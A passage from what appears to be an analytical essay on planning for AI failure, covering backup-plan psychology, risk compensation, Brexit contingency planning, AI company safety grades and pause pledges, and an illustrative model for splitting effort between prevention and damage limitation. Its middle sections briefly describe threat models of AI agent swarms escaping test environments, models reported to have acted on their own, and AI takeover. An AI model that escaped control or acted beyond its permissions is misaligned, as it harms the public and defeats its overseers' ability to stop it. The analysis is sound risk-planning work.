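- People who feel protected may take bigger risks, which economists call risk compensation.
- Preparing for defeat may signal to others that the planners have accepted it.
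- Backup plans may take scarce people away from alignment research.

Any of these could be true without making the plan a mistake. In the earlier example, an emergency plan raised the chance of stopping a misaligned system from 59.5 to 68.5 percent. With a 40 percent chance that such a system appears, the plan lowers the chance of permanent failure from 16.2 to 12.6 percent. To cancel that gain, the side effects would have to raise the chance that a dangerous system appears from 40 to 51.4 percent.

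Suppose safety work lowers that chance from 70 percent to 40, and that its effect is proportional to effort. People would then have to cut their effort by about 38 percent before the plan did more harm than good. If the plan added only a quarter of a percentage point to the chance of success, a cut of about 2 percent would be enough. All four objections are therefore much stronger against plans that barely help.

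### Backup plans and motivation

In *How backup plans can harm goal pursuit*, Shin and Milkman (2016) asked people to unscramble sentences for a small reward, such as a snack. A randomly chosen group first had to think of other ways to find free food on campus. That group solved 6 percent fewer sentences than the others.

Three more experiments gave similar results with other rewards. Tiredness from brainstorming doesn't seem to explain the results, because people who brainstormed about something else did as well as people who hadn't brainstormed. In the last experiment, people with a backup plan also said they wanted the reward less, and this weaker desire accounted for roughly a quarter to a third of the difference in scores.

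Napolitano and Freund came closest to a replication in *First Evidence for "The Backup Plan Paradox"*. In one of their experiments, people negotiated with an imaginary chemical company for a cleaner factory, and some could switch from economic arguments to arguments about chemical disasters. In another, people threw ping-pong balls into a bucket, and some could switch to tennis balls. Both experiments assigned backup plans at random, and having one made no statistically significant difference.

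The effect size in the table is the gap between the two groups divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Experiment | Participants | Average score without a backup plan | Average score with one | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shin and Milkman, snack | 160 | 4.48 | 4.21 | 0.3 |
| Shin and Milkman, skipping a task | 119, in three groups | 7.23 | 6.67 | 0.6 |
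| Shin and Milkman, skipping a task (larger sample) | 368, in three groups | 7.14 | 6.80 | 0.3 |
| Shin and Milkman, $1 | 134 | 3.32 | 2.38 | 0.5 |
| Napolitano and Freund, negotiation | 204 | 4.66 | 4.42 | 0.16 |
| Napolitano and Freund, ball throwing | 160 | 3.49 | 3.17 | 0.16 |

The last two results don't refute the others, because their pooled 95 percent confidence interval, about −0.06 to 0.38, includes both no effect and an effect of 0.3. Even the largest drop in the table, 28 percent in the $1 experiment, is less than the 38 percent that would cancel the benefit of the emergency plan above. This comparison is crude, since solving fewer sentences is not the same as doing less safety research.

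The two teams also mean different things by a backup plan. Napolitano and Freund mean another way to reach the same goal. Shin and Milkman mean a plan for a different, usually less attractive goal, as when a student who wants an academic job plans to apply to Google if that fails. They report that a second route to the same goal made people more committed to it, while a plan for a different goal made them want the original one less. A shutdown plan is a second route to keeping control of AI. Damage limitation aims at a different and worse outcome, so it is more likely to discourage people.

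Shin and Milkman suspect that the effect is weaker when the backup is much less attractive than the main goal, when people are sure they want the main goal, or when someone else makes the backup plan. They didn't test this, but all three conditions would often apply to AI. For example, the possibility of a small utopia under an AI's rule is unlikely to make an alignment researcher relax.

In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Research shows backup plans may keep you from achieving your goal*, Shin suggests delaying a backup plan rather than giving it up, and making one only after "you have done everything you can to achieve your primary goal first". This may be good advice for a job hunter, but it is bad advice for an AI company, because a shutdown mechanism has to be ready before anyone knows whether alignment has worked.

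### Log odds and morale

AI strategists have their own dispute about motivation, but it is over how to talk about bad odds, not whether to have a backup plan. Yudkowsky measured progress in log odds partly for psychological reasons. Someone who doubles humanity's chance of survival from 0.01 to 0.02 percent may find it hard to keep working unless the doubling itself counts as progress, since both figures round to zero.

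A commenter on Ladish's post defends the "dignity" scale as a way of choosing between plans. Two plans may both seem to have no chance of saving humanity, but a person might sense that one is worth three points and the other four. The commenter admits that this helps only if people can judge dignity more finely than they can judge the chance of survival.

The log-odds scale didn't entirely solve the problem for Yudkowsky, who wrote that he had worked hardest when survival seemed about 50 percent likely and was now trying a little less hard. That is a reasonable response to worse odds if success follows a logistic curve, because the same progress in log-odds then raises the chance of survival most when that chance is near 50 percent.

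Ladish objects mainly to the phrase "dying with dignity", which suggests a terminally ill patient accepting death. A leading alignment researcher had told Ladish that they were less motivated because Yudkowsky constantly said every plan would fail. Ladish was sure that people get discouraged this way but unsure how much it matters. Ladish was also very confident that the slogan was counterproductive for Ladish personally, but not very confident that "playing to your outs" would be better for people in general. One commenter suspected that readers liked the new slogan because it was less depressing, not because it gave their work a better direction.

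One researcher's remark and a few people's reports about themselves are weak evidence, and grim talk could either reduce effort or increase it. In Shin and Milkman's theory, people try harder when they expect failure to hurt, so such talk might motivate some people. But the volunteers in their experiments had a good chance of earning the reward, and dread may work differently when failure seems almost certain.

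### Second chances and bigger risks

A backup plan can also reduce effort without affecting anyone's mood, by making the consequences of failure less serious. The psychologist Rob Nijenkamp and colleagues studied this with resits, which let students who fail an exam take it again. In *Do Resit Exams Promote Lower Investments of Study Time?* (2016), students chose how much imaginary study time to spend on a simulated exam. They chose 6.22 units when they had one chance to pass and 5.22 when they had two, a very large effect. Nijenkamp and colleagues argue that studying less was rational, because the students were trying to reach the same goal with the least effort.

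The size of the effect depends on how good the second chance is. In *Controlling the Resit Effect by Means of Investment Depreciation*, Nijenkamp, Nieuwenstein and colleagues (2018) told 70 students how much of their first round of study they would lose before the resit. Students cut back less on studying for the first exam when they stood to lose more. An earlier experiment had found a much smaller effect when students had only a 50 percent chance of getting a resit. An emergency plan that often fails, or that leaves people to start again from very little, should therefore reduce developers' initial effort less than a reliable one would.

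The effect didn't appear when students had to do real studying. In *Second Chances in Learning* (2022), Nijenkamp, Nieuwenstein and colleagues had 46 students memorise pairs of made-up words. They studied for an average of 181 seconds with one chance to pass and 175 seconds with two. The data slightly favoured no effect, by a factor of about 1.7. A later experiment in the same paper suggested that the effect was absent because these students hadn't decided in advance how long to study.

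AI companies decide in advance, through budgets and release schedules, so the imaginary task may be the better guide to their behaviour, even though nobody in it actually studied.

Suppose a company will accept a 16.2 percent chance of permanent failure. With the emergency plan from the earlier example, it could relax its safety work until the chance of a dangerous system reached 51.4 percent. The total risk would then be back at 16.2 percent, and the company would have used the plan's whole benefit to move faster.

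The result is worse if the company overrates the plan. If it believes the plan stops 80 percent of failures, it might accept an 81 percent chance of a dangerous system, because it would expect a total risk of about 16.2 percent (0.81 × 0.2). But the plan stops only 68.5 percent, so the true risk would be about 25.5 percent (0.81 × 0.315). Risk-taking usually outweighs the benefit of a plan only if developers overestimate how well it works or are so eager for speed that they accept more total risk than before. A regulator could limit the damage by requiring the same tests before release whether or not a company has an emergency plan.

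### Evidence from climate policy

Climate researchers have argued for years about whether solar geoengineering would lead to risk compensation. Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. Critics fear that people who hear about it will see less need to cut emissions.

Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2016) tested this in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, a field experiment with more than 650 people in Germany. Participants who had learned about aerosol injection did more to offset carbon emissions than those who hadn't, apparently because they saw it as a threat. This suggests that learning about an alarming backup plan can remind people why they want the main plan to work.

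The result may depend on how the technology is described. *Framing of Geoengineering Affects Support for Climate Change Mitigation* (Raimi et al., 2019) found that Americans worried less about climate change, and supported emission cuts less, when a text presented geoengineering as a major solution. These effects were smaller when the text presented it as a partial solution. By analogy, a government that announces an AI "kill switch" may create more complacency than one that admits the switch might not work.

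A similar dispute concerns adaptation, which means preparing for a warmer climate with measures such as sea walls. In *Earth in the Balance* (1992), Al Gore called adaptation a kind of laziness. He wrote in *The Future* (2013) that he had been wrong, and that people had a moral duty to adapt and cut emissions at the same time. He still thought opponents of emission cuts would offer adaptation as a substitute.

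Carrico and colleagues (2015), in *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?*, found no sign that reading about adaptation reduced Americans' support for emission cuts. This is reassuring about public opinion, but Gore also worried about politicians and lobbyists, and an opinion survey can't show how they will use a backup plan.

Adapting to climate change is also easier to defend than planning to limit damage after an AI takeover, because some warming has already happened and sea walls are useful even if emission cuts succeed.

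### The missing plan for a Leave vote

Before the United Kingdom's June 2016 referendum on European Union membership, the government campaigned to stay and told most departments not to plan for a vote to leave. The only exception, according to *Brexit* (Foster, 2016), was limited work by the Treasury and the Bank of England on the immediate financial effects.

The foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, defended the lack of Brexit planning as a deliberate choice. In Civil Service World's *Lack of Whitehall Brexit planning "not an oversight"*, he recalled that people accused him of scaremongering when he described the likely consequences of leaving. He argued that if departments had studied those consequences and the work had leaked, the public would have seen it as "an unwarranted intervention in the course of the campaign".

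Hammond's objection about signalling could be correct. Suppose the government gives Remain a 75 percent chance and values Remain at 100, a prepared exit at 50 and an unprepared exit at 40. Planning then adds 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 to the expected value. If news of the planning lowered the chance of Remain by more than 5 percentage points, the harm would outweigh that gain. If there were only a 50 percent chance of a leak, the leak would have to lower Remain's chance by more than 10 points.

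Leave won, and in July the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Equipping the Government for Brexit* (2016) called the decision not to plan "gross negligence". May (2016), in *UK Government 'negligent' for not preparing for Brexit, MPs say*, reports the committee's view that the decision had worsened the uncertainty after the vote and left the government to "play catch-up". Civil Service World's *Lack of post-Brexit defence planning put politics over security, says committee* reports that a separate committee of MPs and peers criticised the lack of defence planning.

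The committees reached their verdicts after the bad case had happened, which makes planning look wiser. Nobody knows whether a leak would have changed any votes, or how much a plan would have improved the following months. But the referendum had only two possible results and a date fixed well in advance, and few contingencies are easier to prepare for.

Making contingency planning routine would weaken the signalling objection, because if officials always prepare for every serious possibility, no one can tell from a leaked plan what ministers expect. Bernard Jenkin, who chaired another parliamentary committee, told Dunton (2016), in *Brexit*, that the civil service should be free to make whatever preparations it considers necessary, without government constraint.

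Planning can also signal that a threat is serious. In 2017 the Foreign Affairs Committee warned that failing to plan for leaving the EU without a deal would be a "serious dereliction of duty". According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Foreign Affairs Committee Article 50 dereliction of duty to fail to plan* (2017), the committee thought planning was more urgent if the government was serious about walking away from a bad deal. A negotiator who threatens to leave but hasn't prepared to is probably bluffing. Similarly, an AI company has little reason to fear a shutdown order from a government that couldn't keep its hospitals running afterwards.

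Signalling counts against planning for AI failure only if people read the plan as surrender and do less as a result. Investors might stop funding alignment research, for example, or voters might decide that regulation is pointless. But they might just as easily conclude that the danger is serious, as the Germans who learned about geoengineering seem to have done.

### People taken from alignment research

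Planning for failure can divert work from the effort to succeed even if it has no psychological effect, because a researcher can't spend the same hour on two projects. Napolitano and Freund ran two versions of their negotiation in which people chose whether to prepare a backup argument. In one version, with 247 participants, everyone could read only seven pieces of information, so preparing a backup meant knowing less about the main argument. People who prepared a backup gave an average of 3.92 correct answers out of seven, compared with 4.82 for those who didn't, an effect size of 0.58.

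In the other version, with 248 participants, people could read as much as they liked, and the effect size fell to 0.28. This fits the idea that much of the harm came from dividing limited preparation between the main plan and the backup. But less confident people may have been more likely to prepare a backup, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

Moving researchers to emergency planning does more harm than good only if they were achieving more in their previous work. Suppose 20 researchers lower the chance of a dangerous system from 70 percent to 40 percent. If two of them leave to write the emergency plan, and the remaining 18 together achieve a tenth less than the 20 did, the chance rises to 43 percent. The probability of permanent failure is then 0.43 × 0.315, or about 13.5 percent, which is still better than the 16.2 percent without a plan. If the plan improved the odds by only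 a quarter of a percentage point, moving even one researcher would do more harm than good.

The calculation also assumes that alignment researchers have to write the plan, though power engineers, hospital managers and civil servants could do much of the work.

### The cost of considering only the good case

Even someone who cares only about success is worse off for refusing to think about failure. Newby-Clark and colleagues (2000), in *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios While Predicting Task Completion Times*, asked people when they would finish a task. Some first had to describe how the work might go badly. This didn't change their predictions or make them more accurate, and they consistently rated the bad scenarios as less plausible than the good ones.

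Participants did take pessimistic scenarios into account when predicting someone else's completion time. So an AI company might do better to have outsiders estimate how long its safety work will take. That would fit Shin and Milkman's suspicion that backup plans do less harm when someone else makes them.

Another method is the premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has failed and works out why. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence*, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had people assess a plan for a flu epidemic. Those who did a premortem lost more confidence in it than those who criticised it in other ways. Losing confidence is useful if the plan is bad, but the experiment didn't measure whether anyone's plan improved, and some critics of failure planning would see lower confidence as a drawback.

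Psychologists should be cautious about all such findings. FORRT's *Mental contrasting instigates goal pursuit by linking obstacles of reality*, an entry in a database of replications, records a failed 2026 replication of a study on how thinking about obstacles affects how people pursue their goals. The study didn't test backup plans or premortems, but it is the same kind of research.

### What carries over to AI

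The backup-plan experiments took minutes and offered rewards such as a snack or a dollar, so participants lost almost nothing by trying slightly less hard. An alignment researcher may work for years on a problem that could decide whether their children survive, and nobody has tested whether a backup plan weakens that kind of motivation. Shin and Milkman also limit their claim to goals that depend on effort. If alignment depends mostly on luck, or on how hard the problem turns out to be, a drop in motivation would matter less.

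The risk-taking objection applies more directly to AI developers. Because they compete on speed, they have a commercial reason to treat any new protection as permission to release sooner. They also have a reason to overrate their own emergency plans, the mistake that made a useful plan harmful in the example above. The climate experiments provide little evidence about this because they tested members of the public, who have no commercial reason to ignore a risk.

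Governments, by contrast, can give emergency planning to one department and the regulation of AI companies to another, so neither has to lose motivation or staff. Their main difficulty is the one Hammond described, especially if ministers have promised voters that AI is safe.

A better test than any of these experiments would be to follow AI companies over time and compare how long they test new models before and after adopting a shutdown plan. If testing got shorter, the plan would have to be good enough to make up for the lost testing.

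## How neglected failure planning is, and how to divide effort

If hardly anyone works on failure planning, it can't have taken many people from alignment research. Supporters of failure planning often argue for more of it on the grounds that it is neglected, meaning that it receives little effort relative to its importance. Neglect matters only to the extent that it makes additional work more useful. Almost nobody works on perpetual motion machines, for example, and more work on them wouldn't help.

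### When an empty field is a good sign

People tend to do the most promising projects in a field first, so someone who joins ten researchers is more likely to find a good idea that nobody has tried than someone who joins a thousand. But a field may also be empty because people looked at it and found nothing useful to do.

Suppose a planner thinks a field has a 50 percent chance of containing useful work. If the field does contain useful work, there is a 30 percent chance that nobody works in it, and if it doesn't, the chance is 90 percent. Finding that nobody works there should then lower the planner's estimate from 50 percent to 25. But if hardly anyone has looked at the field, it would probably be empty whether or not it contains useful work. If the two chances are 90 and 95 percent, the estimate falls only to about 49 percent. So the planner needs to know why people stay away as well as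 how few work in the field.

### What the safety grades measure

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, asks outside experts to grade AI companies twice a year. In its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, existential safety was the weakest of six areas. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind got a D, and Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all got an F. The top grade was only slightly higher than in the previous edition, in which none of eight companies scored above a D, according to The Independent.

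The experts judged existential safety on a company's strategy, its monitoring and control of AI systems used internally, its technical safety research, and its support for outside researchers. Monitoring could help a company stop a failure in progress, but most of these criteria concern prevention, and none specifically covers reducing the harm from a failure that has already happened. The low grades are therefore better evidence that prevention is inadequate than that failure planning is neglected. A critic could fairly say that companies with what the reviewers called "no explicit safety strategy" should work out how to keep control of AI before they plan for losing it.

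Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, may be valuable to the people who have to respond to an AI failure even if it only detects trouble, because nobody can stop a failure they haven't noticed. The reviewers doubted that companies should rely on it because, as they correctly noted, "detection is not prevention".

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action and that several of the graders share its concerns. Mistral complained that the approach penalises companies that publish their models' weights. This is a fair objection for some kinds of safety work but a poor defence in emergencies, because a developer can't switch off copies it doesn't run. The grades also rely on evidence only up to 3 June 2026, before Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had acted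 on their own.

### Emergency drills, staff and money

The institute also sent the companies a survey, which five of the nine answered. One question listed elements of an emergency response, and only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, ticked all of them. It reported:

- a tested way to return to an earlier model worldwide within 12 hours
- a tested way to restrict what a model can do
- at least one full live drill in the past year
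- a written plan with a named commander and a round-the-clock duty roster
- a 24-hour line to government agencies

Z.ai was the only company to tick the box for a live drill, yet it got an F for existential safety and has no published safety framework. The Future of Life Institute can't check what companies report, so Z.ai may be better prepared for an emergency than its grade suggests, or it may have been more willing to tick boxes.

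OpenAI said it has incident plans, response leads and staff on call. In 2025 it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering. The withdrawal shows that OpenAI can replace a model quickly, but that model didn't resist being replaced. Anthropic referred the institute to its published policies.

A company also needs someone with the authority to act. The reviewers recommend that OpenAI stop letting its leaders override its Safety Advisory Group, and find it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives. OpenAI said that many of its staff were using the model before outside testers finished, so a dangerous system could cause an emergency inside the company before the testers found the problem.

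The survey provides almost no data for measuring neglect by headcount. Companies were asked how many technical staff worked on safety, and of those that described their teams, only Z.ai gave a number, "10+". That team works on immediate product safety, such as blocking attempts to get round a model's safeguards.

Funding figures are no more precise. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit linked to the company, has initially committed $25 billion to health and what it calls AI resilience. In March 2026 it promised to invest at least the first $1 billion within a year. OpenAI's examples of resilience work are independent testing, stronger industry standards and basic safety research, which are mostly preventive. OpenAI didn't give the survey a separate figure for resilience, let alone for emergency response or damage limitation.

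### Anthropic's pause pledge

According to *All the labs AI safety plans* (2025), Anthropic had publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm until it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptably low. In February 2026 it replaced this unilateral pledge with a promise to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors were doing.

Besides Anthropic's retreat, the reviewers found that OpenAI had left itself room to relax its requirements if competitors did, Google DeepMind had effectively voided its earlier commitment, and Meta had also backed away. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". This is plausible, because a company that loosens its rules whenever a rival does gives the rival a reason to loosen its own.

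The companies' reason is that pausing alone could hurt them. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone gains if everyone slows down but a company that slows down alone may fall behind. If every company promises to pause only when its rivals do, they can all keep their promises whether everyone pauses or nobody does. A joint agreement could settle which happens. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's chief executive have all supported the option of a joint pause, but no company has promised to go first, and the proposals don't specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

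Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause even when it would rather not, but a company can still pause without a pledge. Axios reports that by early September 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI said they had slowed development over safety concerns, then resumed after adding safeguards.

A pledge not to build a system until safeguards are ready is a form of prevention, so its removal is not direct evidence that failure planning is neglected. But emergency plans also need triggers that people agree on beforehand, and companies have shown that they will revise such triggers under competitive pressure.

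### What companies rehearse for "the day after"

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 9 October 2026) reported that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through what might follow a disaster. They expect a large event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. It might come from a swarm of AI agents that escapes a company's test environment, or from a person who misuses a publicly available model.

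The planning is mainly about political fallout. The planners assume that Democrats will do well in the midterm elections and then move quickly to shut AI down. They also expect Congress to struggle with the subject, and they think a shutdown would be hard because the economy depends heavily on AI investment and anyone can already download many capable models. They mainly work on educating members of Congress. They don't expect regulation to pass now, but they want to influence the laws that politicians would turn to after a disaster.

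In these plans, loss of control is a possible cause of the crisis. Curi describes no exercise in which staff have to find escaped agents, shut them down or check for surviving copies, though such exercises may exist. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's teams work through "a range of potential scenarios" in preparedness exercises, which could include regaining control. Anthropic declined to comment.

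The planners also assume that Congress will still be making laws after the disaster, so the companies are preparing for one that humanity survives with its institutions intact. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* defines an AI catastrophe as an event that kills at least dozens of people or does billions of dollars of damage. An attack on the power supply could easily meet that definition, but people would recover from it.

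This kind of planning could still affect whether AI goes well. Laws written in the weeks after a disaster may last for decades, and legislators who understand the technology will probably write better ones. But the companies would have a strong interest in avoiding the strictest proposals, such as a ban on superintelligence, so what they teach Congress may make a later failure either more or less likely.

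Many insiders told Curi that they expect a major event within six to twelve months. But Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* quotes Greg Notch of the security company Expel calling Amodei's warning about a swarm taking over the internet "far-fetched".

### Which kinds of failure planning are neglected

The evidence is much too thin for exact shares, but it supports a rough ranking.

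| Kind of work | Who is doing it | How neglected |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Safety teams at the leading companies and many outside researchers | Least neglected, though the grades suggest it is still inadequate |
| Stopping a failure in progress | RAND and a few other groups with emergency plans, members of Congress with shutdown bills, companies with rollback procedures | Neglected, but attracting more attention |
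| Recovery | Researchers on food supplies and refuges, mostly with other disasters in mind | Neglected for AI, partly covered by general disaster planning |
| Damage limitation | A handful of researchers, such as Finnveden and those who study spite | Most neglected |

Planning for what to do after alignment succeeds may be neglected too. In the newsletter *AI #197*, thezvi is glad that people are "at long last" discussing what they would do with an aligned superintelligence. If both kinds of planning are neglected, neglect alone doesn't favour planning for failure over planning for life after success.

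### Why so few people do it

A forum post by Bridge, *No Plans for Misaligned AI*, complains of never having seen a plan for what people would do if advanced AI turned out to be misaligned. Bridge suggests three reasons:

- The subject is depressing.
- Most scenarios in which AI disempowers humanity look like science fiction, so serious academics avoid them.
- People assume that nothing can be done once AI is misaligned, which Bridge thinks is a mistake.

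The complaint that failure planning is neglected is now out of date for emergencies, since several groups have written plans for stopping a misaligned system. It is still nearly true of planning for what happens after a completed takeover.

Gloom can't be the whole explanation, because alignment researchers already spend their careers thinking about human extinction. They may find that bearable because they hope to prevent it, a hope that damage limitation doesn't offer. The science-fiction explanation fits recent events better. Emergency planning was just as depressing before July 2026 as after, but members of Congress proposed a shutdown law within weeks of the two companies' disclosures. Damage limitation can't become respectable in the same way, because by the time an event showed that people needed it, it would be too late to plan.

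Commercial incentives probably matter too, though Bridge doesn't mention them. A company would have no customers for a plan for life under its own misaligned AI, and publishing one would mean admitting that its product might take over the world.

The rival explanation is that people neglect damage limitation because little can be done. Both sides can agree that researchers avoid the work because they feel helpless, and disagree only about whether the researchers are right. Bridge argues that people might keep some influence if AI capabilities grow slowly, and expects about ten hours of thought to produce a very basic playbook. Finnveden's list of projects suggests that ideas are easy to come up with, but doesn't show that any of them would work. So far, researchers have shown only that training can shift attitudes such as caution in AI systems that people still control.

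So the neglect is partly reasonable. The fact that few people work on damage limitation is only weak evidence against it, because few seem to have examined it closely and rejected it. The difficulty of testing whether a trait would survive a takeover is better evidence against it.

### A model for dividing effort

How much effort damage limitation deserves depends on how quickly returns diminish. A simple assumption is that returns are logarithmic, meaning that every doubling of effort does the same amount of good. Going from 10 people to 20 would then help as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

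Let x be the share of effort that goes to raising the chance of success, and y the share that goes to making failure less bad, with x + y = 1. As in the expected-value formula, emergency plans count towards x along with prevention. The total benefit, apart from a constant, is

2 ln x + 0.25 ln y

The weights 2 and 0.25 come from five inputs. All of them are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them.

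- For prevention, the weight is 100 × 0.02 = 2. Success is worth 100 more than failure, and multiplying effort by about 2.7 (the number e, the base of natural logarithms) raises the chance of success by 2 percentage points.
- For making failure less bad, the weight is 0.5 × 10 × 0.05 = 0.25. The chance of failure is 50 percent, planning could at best make a failure 10 units better, and multiplying effort by e achieves 5 percent of that improvement.

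The split is best when moving a little effort from one side to the other would make no difference. With logarithmic returns, the next unit of effort is worth the weight divided by the effort already there, so

2/x = 0.25/y

This gives x = 2/2.25 and y = 0.25/2.25, a split of about 89 to 11. Prevention gets most of the effort because it has eight times the weight.

Now suppose, again only for illustration, that 99 percent of current effort goes to prevention and 1 percent to making failure less bad. The next unit of effort is worth 2/0.99 ≈ 2.02 in prevention and 0.25/0.01 = 25 in making failure less bad, about 12 times as much, even though the best split gives the failure side only 11 percent of the total.

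The 12-fold difference applies only to the next unit of effort and shrinks as people move into failure planning. Moving from a 99:1 split to the best split would add about 0.39 units, as much as raising the chance of success by 0.39 percentage points. Moving to 95:5 would capture 83 percent of that gain. So if the inputs are roughly right, a planner can conclude that 1 percent is too little without knowing whether the best share is 5 percent or 11.

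An individual should also consider their own skills. In the example, someone who is more than 12 times as productive in alignment research as in damage limitation should stay in alignment research.

The model can also include emergency planning, which aims to stop failures in progress. Suppose prevention's weight of 2 consists of 1.5 for alignment research and 0.5 for emergency planning. The best split is then about 67 percent for alignment research, 22 percent for emergency planning and 11 percent for damage limitation, which aims to make failure less bad. If the current split were 95, 4 and 1 percent, the next unit of effort would do about 8 times as much good in emergency planning as in alignment research, and about 16 times as much in damage limitation as in alignment research.

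### When the first steps achieve little

Logarithmic returns flatter an empty field. As effort approaches zero, the value of the next unit becomes infinite, so the formula would always recommend sending at least one person, even to a hopeless project. A more cautious version replaces ln y with

ln(1 + y/k)

where a larger k means that the first units achieve less. If k is 0.05, the next unit at a 99 to 1 split is worth about 4.2 on the failure side, twice as much as in prevention, not 12 times. The best split becomes 93 to 7. If k is 0.125 or more, the best amount to spend on making failure less bad is nothing.

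The result can also change if damage limitation needs a minimum amount of effort to be useful. Suppose it achieves nothing until it has 20 percent of all effort, perhaps because researchers need to run experiments on the largest models. With increasing returns like these, the worst choice is a compromise that falls short of the threshold. Raising damage limitation's share from 1 percent to 10 would reduce prevention by about 0.19 units and gain nothing. Raising it to 20 percent would reduce prevention by about 0.43 units, which would be worthwhile only if damage limitation then achieved more than that.

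Few projects would have such a high threshold. A few people could write a basic playbook in a few weeks, and researchers have already studied risk aversion in fairly small models. The threshold would be a more serious problem for research on traits that appear only in the most capable systems.

### When nobody can influence failure

If the helplessness argument is right and planning can't change how bad a failure is, the 0.05 in the second weight becomes 0, and all the effort should go to raising the chance of success.

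Someone who only doubts that failure can be influenced gets a different answer. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the 0.05 is right and a 70 percent chance that nobody can influence failure at all. The weight falls from 0.25 to 0.075, and the best split becomes 96 to 4. If the current split were 99 to 1, the next unit of effort would still do about 3.7 times as much good on the failure side as in prevention. The 99 to 1 split would be right only if the chance of any influence were about 8 percent or less.

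A higher chance of failure makes it more likely that damage limitation will be needed, but it also changes how much prevention can achieve. If success follows the logistic curve described earlier, prevention is 36 percent as effective when the chance of success is 10 or 90 percent as it is when the chance is 50 percent.

| Chance of failure | Weight of prevention | Weight of making failure less bad | Best split |
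|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.72 | 0.05 | 94 to 6 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.25 | 89 to 11 |
| 90% | 0.72 | 0.45 | 62 to 38 |

So, as in the earlier break-even example, a pessimist has more reason than an optimist to work on damage limitation.

### Side effects and shared benefits

In the model, work on one side doesn't affect the other. But failure planning could do harm by weakening motivation, encouraging companies to take bigger risks, or producing an AI with a distorted concern for people. Suppose each percentage point of effort spent on failure planning lowered the chance of success by 0.1 points, in addition to the loss from displacing prevention work. The best split would then be about 98 percent prevention and 2 percent failure planning. If the added harm were 0.23 points, the best split would be 99 to 1, and if it were greater, even 1 percent on failure planning would be too much.

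Other work helps both to prevent failure and to limit the damage, such as the research Finnveden proposes into how training shapes an AI's behaviour. At the best split, the next unit of effort is worth 2.25 on either goal. A project that is half as good as a specialised one at each goal is therefore also worth 2.25, and one that is 60 percent as good at each is worth 2.7. A funder with a separate budget for each goal could still reject the better project from both, because it does less for either goal than a specialised project does.

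At a 99 to 1 split, the same half-and-half project would be worth about 13.5, nearly seven times as much as pure prevention. Such projects may be the most practical way to correct the neglect of failure planning, because an alignment team can take them on without reassigning anyone to another team.

### How moral views change the split

The 10 in the second weight is the most that planning could improve the outcome of a failure, and people with different values would choose very different numbers.

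Someone who cares mainly about future human lives might use 1, and someone who cares mainly about people alive today might use 50, roughly in line with the earlier scores for surviving a takeover. Someone who gives great weight to suffering might use 100, because the worst failures could contain so much of it. The other inputs stay the same, and all of these numbers are illustrative too.

| What matters most | Possible improvement | Weight of making failure less bad | Best split |
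|---|---|---|---|
| Future human lives | 1 | 0.025 | 99 to 1 |
| Original example | 10 | 0.25 | 89 to 11 |
| People alive today | 50 | 1.25 | 62 to 38 |
| Avoiding suffering | 100 | 2.5 | 44 to 56 |

On the first of these views, a 99 to 1 split is about right and doesn't show neglect. But people who care about future lives may care about more than human ones. Someone who thinks AI systems could have good lives after a takeover might put the possible improvement at 10 or far more.

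Bridge appeals to the third view, arguing that most people consider it more important to relieve suffering than to promote pleasure. Turning a terrible future into a slightly bad one would then be especially valuable. But the same concern also makes prevention more valuable. If the possibility of extreme suffering lowers the average value of a failure from 0 to −50, then success is worth 150 more than failure, up from 100. Prevention's weight rises from 2 to 3, and its best share of the effort rises from 44% back to about 55%.

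People who are unsure which view is right have no agreed way to combine them. Someone who gives the three views equal weight could average the possible improvements, which come to about 50, and put 39 percent of the effort into making failure less bad. Or they could average the three recommended shares and get 32 percent. The first method assumes that a unit of value means the same on every view, so the view with the largest numbers has the most influence. The second avoids that problem but ignores how much is at stake on each view.

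Doubts about influence can cancel out even a large moral difference, because the model multiplies the possible improvement by the share of it that effort achieves. Suppose someone puts the possible improvement at 100 but thinks effort achieves only 0.5 percent of it instead of 5 percent. The weight is then 0.5 × 100 × 0.005 = 0.25, and the best split is again 89 to 11.
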